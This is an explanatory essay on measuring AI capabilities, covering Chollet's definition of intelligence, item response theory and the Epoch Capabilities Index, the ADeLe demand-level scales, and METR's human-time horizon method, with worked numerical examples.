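GD is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system's training covered. P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, with a GD of 0.6 and a P of 0.1 for both. If E is 0.2 for one and 1.1 for the other, GD / (P + E) is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first counts as four times as intelligent on this task.

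A quicker learner would also score higher on universal intelligence, because a slow one misses rewards while it is learning. But the score doesn't depend on where skill comes from, so a program with the best strategy for the game built in would score at least as well as one that had to learn it. Hernández-Orallo likewise says that an evaluator needs to know only whether a system acts properly in due time. Chollet objects that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. His definition explains why a chess program that beats everyone can seem unintelligent.

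It also requires information that evaluators rarely have. Outsiders don't know what a language model learned from its training data, and nobody can measure all the relevant experience of a twenty-year-old. Chollet's formal versions of these quantities are based on the lengths of shortest programs, so they cannot be computed exactly either and depend on a reference machine.

Chollet thinks that tests should cover the kinds of task that people can do, and he doesn't aim for a universal scale. He could not measure priors and experience, so he designed the ARC puzzles to keep them roughly equal across test-takers. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as what objects are and how to count, and each puzzle gives only a few examples. This works as long as developers don't train their systems on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize finds out how hard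 the newer ARC tasks are by giving them to people.

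## Comparing systems on a scale fitted to their scores

Two systems' scores are directly comparable when both systems did the same tasks under the same conditions, but most pairs of AI systems have few tests in common. An old model may have scores only on benchmarks that are trivial for every new model, and few people run the newest benchmarks on models that would score zero. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would have.

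A model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested on hard ones, so comparing averages would not work. Schools have the same problem when students take different exams, and psychologists developed item response theory partly to deal with it.

### Item response theory

Item response theory places test-takers and items on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the distance between them. In the three-parameter version, this probability is

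$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The guessing parameter c is the success rate of someone with almost no ability, which might be 0.25 on a question with four options. The slope a sets how sharply the item separates test-takers whose ability is near its difficulty. For an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the success rates are:

| Ability θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
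| Probability of a correct answer | 14% | 26% | 55% | 84% | 96% |

An analyst can learn a lot from this item about whether a system's ability is 2 or 4, but little about whether it is 5 or 6, because a system at 5 or 6 would almost certainly pass.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer program searches for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. It has to estimate both together, because strong systems are those that pass hard items, and hard items are those that only strong systems pass. This works because there are usually far more answers than unknowns. If 50 systems each answer 200 items, the program has 10,000 answers from which to estimate 50 abilities and 200 difficulties.

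In principle this also removes a weakness of plain failure rates, which rise whenever weaker test-takers join the group. With item response theory, the extra failures can lower the newcomers' estimated ability without raising the item's estimated difficulty. That works only if the items have roughly the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. Four-digit multiplication is harder for people than a question about a short story, but the story question is harder for a calculator program. No single pair of difficulties fits both, so the estimates for a mixed group depend on how many of each it contains.

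Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, are the counterpart for head-to-head contests. The opponent's rating takes the place of the item's difficulty:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. After each game the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for surprising results. LMArena, a public website, rates language models similarly, using visitors' votes on which of two answers is better. LMArena needs new votes for each new model, whereas Ho and colleagues could use existing benchmark results.

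### Linking two benchmarks through a third system

Suppose system A has taken only an easy benchmark, E, and system B has taken only a hard one, H. A third system has taken both, so its scores can link the two benchmarks. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every slope be 1 and leave out guessing. A system then scores 50% when its ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below.

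If the difficulty of E is set to 0, the linking system's score of 73% on E gives it an ability of about 1. It scores 12% on H, so the difficulty of H must be about two units above that ability, at 3. System A scores 88% on E, which gives it an ability of 2. System B scores 50% on H, which gives it an ability of 3.

| | Score on E (difficulty 0) | Score on H (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
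| Linking system | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| System A | 88% | not tested; 27% predicted | 2 |
| System B | not tested; 95% predicted | 50% | 3 |

B ranks above A, although B's only score is 50% and A's is 88%. The two predictions make the claim testable. If someone ran A on H and it scored 60% instead of the predicted 27%, the single scale would be wrong about A or H.

The comparison also assumes that the linking system has the same ability on E as on H. Suppose its developer had trained it on some of E's items, and it would otherwise have scored 50% on E. That score would put its ability at 0, H's difficulty at 2, and B's ability at 2, the same as A's. B's apparent lead would then come entirely from the linking system's inflated score. One such error matters much less when there are many linking systems.

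### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues used this method to put benchmarks of different ages and difficulties on one scale, and Epoch AI publishes regularly updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, paid for the original research, and two of the researchers work there. The equation is

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

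C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the earlier curve without the guessing parameter, applied to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answer to one item. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because developers rarely publish results for individual items. But splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would then give the same questions about twice as much weight in the fit.

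Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and took other scores from developers and public leaderboards. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. They fixed two of the values for ability, difficulty and slope, and estimated the other 253 by minimizing the gaps between predicted and actual scores.

Ho and colleagues had to fix two numbers because the scores cannot determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. They gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its "high" setting, has an ability of 2.65.

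The published index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fitting method has also changed to a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value. Epoch AI reports the average of these values and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's value, if the statistical model is right.

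Slopes still differ between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models near that difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range of models.

### How fast the frontier has risen

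These values for leading models come from Epoch AI's list of frontier results:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
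| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Small leads like this are uncertain. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a point apart, and each has an interval about six points wide.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scores of the best non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. In the original paper, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on the index, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index.

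That rate was a fairly good forecast. Extending it from GPT-5 for 13 months gives about 164 for September 2026, two points below Astra's score. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has changed the fitting method since the paper.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to ask how much progress came from better methods rather than more computing power. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability fell about sixfold each year. But this estimate is based on only three families of Llama models, and the estimates for individual families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

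### Whether progress sped up in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models' abilities, estimating the date of the join from the data. The best fit put the join at April 2024. The slope rose from 0.35 units a year before that date to 0.69 afterwards, a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

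Ho and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the procedure typically detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if it caught every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report one when progress had accelerated as when it hadn't (1 divided by 0.38). They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, and combining it with other evidence.

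Later data make the change of pace more credible. Epoch AI reports a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. The faster rise has now lasted about two years. However, the later data come from the same index, so they would share any distortion in the original scale.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models began improving faster that year, and that they set the frontier's trend because they took over the frontier. Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this view, each company may have accelerated once, when it adopted large-scale training for reasoning, and Anthropic's later acceleration would need no separate explanation,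 such as AI systems helping to develop their successors.

Epoch AI's list gives this some support. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 12.5 points a year between February 2024 and August 2025, with no obvious break in 2024, and by about 21 points a year from August 2025 to June 2026. These rates depend on which models are chosen as the start and end points, and the timing alone doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up. But the example shows that a frontier made up of different companies' models can change pace when the leader changes.

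### Whether a point is always the same size

Talk of steady or accelerating progress assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scores alone cannot establish this. Suppose an analyst replaces every ability C with C′ = e^C and every difficulty D with D′ = e^D, and rewrites the curve to match:

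$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}} = \frac{1}{1+(D'/C')^{\alpha}}$$

Both scales predict the same scores. But a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the first scale is growth of 73% a year on the second, where each year's gain is larger than the last. The line on Epoch AI's chart is straight partly because the chart uses the first scale.

Even if the scale is not stretched, the data do not determine the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it performed about as well as the S-shaped curve, with a model's score typically differing from the prediction by about ten percentage points in both cases.

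A sudden change of pace is less affected by this problem. Any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The index is therefore better evidence that progress sped up at a particular time than that models improved as much in 2026 as in 2023. But with only a few frontier models each year, a gradual acceleration can look sudden.

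Gaps on the fitted scale do not always match users' impressions of progress. When Ho and colleagues added older data, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, or that scarce data on GPT-3 made its estimate unreliable. Users may also care about things the benchmarks don't measure.

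Points on the index are easier to interpret when compared with an outside measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested useful work directly by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

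### Whether one dimension is enough

A single ability predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' fit explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. Desai and colleagues similarly found that one shared ability predicted answers on two capability benchmarks almost as well as a separate ability for each.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also change places when Epoch AI calculates the index for one subject at a time:

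| | All benchmarks | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given by Lee | 167 |

Astra's score of 170 means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general index of 170. A software company that chose between the two models by their general scores would pick the one that does worse on the company's kind of work.

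Kearns used an equation from factor analysis to infer hidden abilities from benchmark scores. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Burnham applied it to nearly the same data that Ho and colleagues used, and found that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to the general ability in the index. He called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

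Other analyses also found more than one dimension. Ho and colleagues report that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a few components that explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within a family of models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Desai and colleagues mention an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues that had separate factors for reasoning and bias. The bias test BBQ depended more on the reasoning factor than on the bias factor.

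The factors also depend on which models are included and how their scores are analyzed. In Krakauer's analysis, described earlier, one dimension explained much less of the variation after reasoning models arrived. Kearns's dominant factor broke up when the same models' scores were put on a curved scale.

These results make it hard to treat the factors as fixed properties of machines. Kearns thinks the dominant one mostly reflects model size, and "Claudiness" describes how Anthropic's models differ from the rest. This second factor could disappear if Anthropic trained its next models differently or an analyst left its models out. In people, by contrast, psychologists have found similar factors across many populations.

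A single number is still useful for following broad trends, as long as most models improve at most things together. It is least reliable for specialised models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these can have a low index and still be very capable in their own fields.

### What the missing scores can hide

A fit can be reliable despite missing scores if the gaps are unrelated to how well a model would have done, but the two are often related. Developers may publish only the benchmarks on which their model did well, which would raise its estimated ability. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

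Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with others on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the reported group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.10 and 0.37). This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because the test used only 19 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as a target even if just one developer had ever reported it. Epoch AI has since noted some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the best closed models.

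Very low and very high scores cause a different problem, because small changes in them correspond to large changes in estimated ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, while going from 1% to 2% corresponds to 0.70 units, more than a year of progress at the paper's average rate. On a test of 100 items, one lucky answer could raise a score from 1% to 2%. New benchmarks often have only low scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated how hard these benchmarks were. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

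According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use and added many private benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few models have scores on both the public and the private tests, so the two sets of results are only loosely connected, and Anthropic's internal values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

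### Why old values change

o1 scores 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in another, although the model did not change. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated ability of every model tested on that benchmark.

In the linking example, suppose a second linking system scores 73% on E and 27% on H. Its results imply that H has a difficulty of 2, while the first linking system's results imply 3. A least-squares fit to all the scores gives about 2.4. System B scored 50% on H, so its estimated ability falls from 3 to about 2.4 without anyone testing it again. System A stays at 2 because its only score is on E, whose difficulty is fixed, so B's lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.4.

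The change in o1's value is small compared with its 90% interval, which is almost three points wide. Other values have changed more. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 points at its "high" setting in an early edition and 141.1 in the later list. Some of that increase may be because the list now has one value for each model instead of one for each setting.

Fixing the values of two models can also change the scores of others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI defines their values. If new results showed that GPT-5 was weaker than earlier data had suggested, its index would stay at 150 and other models would rise relative to it. A reader who compared values from different editions could mistake this rise for progress, so both values should come from the same edition.

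Choosing different benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues dropped a random share of the benchmarks 100 times and got a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The general upward trend therefore does not depend on a few benchmarks. But the benchmarks all came from one collection, which Ho and colleagues say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so this test cannot show how fast models have improved at work that the collection does not cover.

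Refitting is reasonable because later editions use more evidence, but it makes the index awkward to use in a rule whose meaning must stay the same for years. If a regulator required extra safety tests for every model above 160, a model just below the line could cross it because another company had published new scores. The regulator could freeze one edition, but new models would soon reach the ceiling of its benchmarks, and adding harder ones would require a new fit. Defining the levels by something outside the tested systems, such as human working time, avoids this particular problem.

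## Comparing systems on a scale anchored outside them

A scale is anchored if its levels are defined without reference to the tested systems. Researchers can define the levels by describing what makes an item demanding and rating each item against that description, or by measuring how long people take to do a task.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", takes the first approach. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, bases its published time horizon on the second.

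### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe is an attempt at the ability-oriented evaluation that Hernández-Orallo, one of its developers, had asked for in 2017. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published it in *Nature* as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, after a 2025 preprint of the same title. They started from an earlier taxonomy of 14 abilities based on research on people, other animals and AI. They adapted seven that apply to language models, leaving out others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven into narrower abilities. They then added scales for knowledge and for other things that make an item hard:

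| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; three kinds of metacognition; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how long it would take a person) |

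Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what people usually learn in elementary school, level 3 in high school, and level 5 in graduate study or beyond.

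Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each item is to guess, from 0 to 100. Multiple-choice questions, which a system can get right by luck, score lower than open questions.

The levels are meant to have a fixed relation to human performance. An item is at level *l* if a group of 10^*l* people has more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. This means a success rate of about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3, falling about tenfold with each further level.

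These rates are hard to reconcile with the knowledge rubrics, since it isn't obvious that only 0.3% of people could answer a typical high-school question. Romero and colleagues have begun to check the levels against human results. But *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an outside analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that uses some of their data, describes extrapolation to the whole human population as too fragile for now. So the scale is still anchored mainly by the wording of the rubrics.

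### From item ratings to an ability

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, including law school entrance exams, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate every item on all 18 scales, then gave the items to 15 language models.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they use only items whose demand on every other scale is no higher. For quantitative reasoning at level 3, for example, they use items rated 3 on that scale and 3 or lower on all the others. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The curve is like those of item response theory, except that success falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

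In this invented example, someone makes a benchmark harder by adding twelve copies of every level-5 item:

| Demand level | Model's success rate | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 79% | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 57% | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 33% | 300 | 3,900 |
| **Average score** | | **62%** | **39%** |

The model's average falls by 23 points, but its ability stays at 4.3 because its success rate at each level hasn't changed. The fit gives the same weight to every level with at least 100 items, so the extra copies don't affect it. Testing other models wouldn't change the 4.3 either.

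The model with an ability of 4.3 fails 43% of level-4 items, so it can't do them reliably. The 50% rule also doesn't work for weak models, some of which fail most items even at the lowest levels. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues formally define ability as the area under the curve, which is close to the 50% point only if the curve starts near 100%. A model that succeeds on 62% of items at level 0 and 50% at level 1 would have an ability of about 1.9 rather than 1.

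### What common benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. In an article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team compares what the makers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with what the ratings show. For SciBench, a set of university science problems, 40% of the scales identified by either the makers or the ratings are identified by both. The overlap is 33% for Omni-MATH, 25% for ChemLLMBench, and 17% for both MMLU-Pro and a mathematics benchmark. The other nine have no overlap.

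That sounds worse than it is, because the criterion is strict. To count as measuring an ability, a benchmark needs enough items at a range of difficulty levels. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of TimeQA, which is meant to test reasoning about time but has only medium-difficulty questions. Such a test may well require that ability, but it can't show how much of the ability a system has.

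Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, makes low demands on reasoning, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence of advanced reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, is hard mainly because of the knowledge it requires. Its most difficult subset, GPQA Diamond, demands slightly less reasoning than the full set, yet developers often cite scores on it as evidence of reasoning.

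One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scores almost perfectly on GSM8K. It scores 61.8% on an easy set of olympiad problems and 13.3% on a hard one. Zhou and colleagues say that reasoning demands are mostly around level 3 in the easy set and level 4 in the hard one, and that the model's ability lies in this range, where its success rate falls fastest.

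This probably explains part of the drop. On a curve with a slope of 1, one additional level would lower a score of 61.8% to about 37%, still far above 13.3%. Either the model's curve is much steeper or other demands contribute. The hard set is also somewhat more demanding in abstraction, metacognition and volume.

### What the 15 profiles show

The 15 models were OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models and Qwen models trained by DeepSeek. Their average scores on the battery ranged from 10% for babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for o1. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative problems and abstraction, as expected, and also at understanding other minds.

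In both the Llama and Qwen families, abilities rose less from the second-largest model to the largest than between smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of diminishing returns to size, because an ability scale has no upper limit, whereas average scores would flatten as they approached 100%. But they had only five Llama and four Qwen models, and the steps in size were unequal. The battery also has few items hard enough to separate the best models in each family.

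### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 18 demand levels and how hard the item was to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

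These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Information given to the predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Only GPT-4o's opinion of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
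| That opinion plus Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

The full set of ratings did best in every column. It also beat two less interpretable methods, one based on numerical representations of the item's words and one that fine-tuned a Llama model for prediction. Its advantage over these methods was largest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also accurate on items from familiar tasks. When the predictor gave a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded about 70% of the time.

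But on new benchmarks, where a user would most need the method, the full ratings are only 0.048 better than asking GPT-4o how hard each question looks. The detailed rubrics add information, but much of what makes a question predictable is its general difficulty, which a language model can judge without them.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure matches the two models' AUROCs on new items from familiar tasks, which were 0.882 and 0.870. Their AUROCs on new tasks were lower, at 0.851 and 0.843. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

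### Whether a language model can do the rating

To check GPT-4o's ratings, people separately rated a sample of about 50 items per scale. They then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing those of the others. Zhou and colleagues report an agreement (r_WG) of 0.83 between people before the discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus. r_WG is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones.

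This degree of agreement allows for fairly large errors. In the standard version of the statistic, two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale get 0.83. That may be good enough for an average over thousands of items, but an individual rating could easily be wrong by a level.

Some errors were much larger. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 on a knowledge scale, while people rated it at level 0. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o always gave the higher rating when the two differed by at least two levels on an item's most demanding scale. Overrating an easy item makes a model that passes it look more able than it is.

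GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, so it might misrate the same items it answers incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues checked whether its wrong answers were correlated with differences between its ratings and people's. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.06), but correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, and 50 items are too few to tell whether these values are due to chance.

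Replacing the rater is a more convincing test. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o, the average AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.835 rather than 0.838. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model, which agreed less with people, gave 0.803. The results therefore don't depend on one particular model, although language models trained on similar text could share the same errors.

An evaluator who changes raters still has to check that the new rater applies the levels in the same way. If the new rater rated every item half a level higher, every system's measured ability would rise by about half a level, even though no system had changed. Ratings from different years can be compared only if the same rater produced them or if both raters have rated a common set of items.

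### Whether newer models have outgrown the items

Zhou and colleagues correctly say that their scales do not saturate, since the scales could be extended to level 6 or 10, but the battery has no items rated above 5. The outside analysis gathered profiles for 21 models and found that at least one had passed level 5 on every scale. Its estimates of ability above 5 are extrapolated from items that the strongest models mostly get right.

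Such extrapolations are sensitive to small differences. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of level-3 items and 90% of level-5 items. An S-shaped curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 10.9. If the model got 88% of the level-5 items right instead, the curve would cross 50% at level 9.2. A drop of two percentage points, which a few faulty answer keys could cause, lowers the estimated ability by 1.7 levels.

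The actual fit uses more levels and assumes that success falls to zero by level 20. That assumption keeps the curve from extending indefinitely, but it gives no information about what a model can do at level 8. Some parts of the scales also have few items. One level of verbal expression has a single usable item, while one level of a knowledge scale has 4,140.

The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced quickly since the first version, and it has asked other researchers to help build the next one. New items would need to be harder and of different kinds. The current items are all text, and models answer them without tools, so the battery is a poor measure of agents that browse the web or work on a large program for hours. The outside analysis also included no results for Claude models.

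### Putting people on the scale

An anchored scale can include people who are not part of the population that defines it. The outside analysis did this with 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test taken by students aged 13 and 14. The researchers had each question's demand levels and the share of students who answered it correctly, but not individual students' answers.

They therefore invented a hypothetical student who gets right every question that at least 20% of real students got right, and no others. This student represents roughly the top fifth of students, and they calculated its abilities in nearly the same way as a model's. Language models passed this student's level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales that could be compared.

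Real students are less orderly than this, since a good student sometimes misses an easy question and gets a hard one right. That would flatten the curve and could move the estimated ability. The comparison also covers only one age group and one school test, so it doesn't show when models overtook working adults.

### Whether the abilities are real

The predictions above are good evidence that the demand ratings are useful, but they don't test the 18 ability scores, because the random forest doesn't use them. It learns directly from each model's results how combinations of demands affect success.

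Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that does use the ability scores. For each scale it compares a model's ability *a* with the item's demand *d*, and then combines the results:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}, \qquad S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

S is the predicted chance of success and *n* is the number of values combined, including one for guessability in the full version. When the setting *r* is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and lower settings give more weight to the weakest scale. The best setting tested, 0.25, gave an average AUROC of 0.757, well below the random forest's 0.838.

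The preprint uses a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 to illustrate how a profile can explain failure. The system should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. On that scale, the formula gives a 12% chance of success. But the other scales give 73%, 95% and 88%, and with *r* = 0.25 the combined prediction is 57%, ignoring guessability. The formula that predicts best therefore lets strengths on other scales make up for a weakness that, according to the explanation, should be enough to cause failure.

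The way items are selected causes a related problem. The outside analysis gives the example of a model that knows a lot of mathematics and very little natural science. If the model fails an item rated 4 for mathematics and 3 for natural science, its mathematics ability score falls, even though it failed for lack of science. Its science score is unaffected, because science was not the item's highest demand.

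The spatial reasoning scale also fails a basic check. If spatial reasoning is an ability and the rubric measures the demand for it, models should do worse as that demand rises. On items where no other scale's demand was higher, this held for 17 of the 18 scales but not for spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable items, which is plausible, but the spatial scores still have little support.

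The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little as long as researchers build predictive models and keep the scales that help. This is a reasonable way to develop a useful tool, but it makes the 18 abilities more or less a convenient way to organize the data, and another team could divide them differently. Six ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as 19, and the six most important ones aren't the same for every model family.

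The preprint describes its explanations as causal, but ratings of existing items can't establish this, because items that are high on one demand are often high on others. Changing one demand at a time would give stronger evidence. A researcher could write pairs of items that differ only in how much knowledge they require, and check whether a model with a low knowledge score loses more accuracy on the harder item than a model with a high score.

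### Human working time as a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant experience doing tasks, mostly in software. For each task, they averaged the times of the people who succeeded, and they used estimates for some tasks that nobody had timed.

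Their average is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours and another in 9, the task counts as 6 hours long. A third person who gives up after 12 hours doesn't affect the result, so the recorded length of hard tasks is probably too short.

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time:

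$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, β is how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. Each doubling of the human time has the same effect on the exponent. For a system with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
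|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

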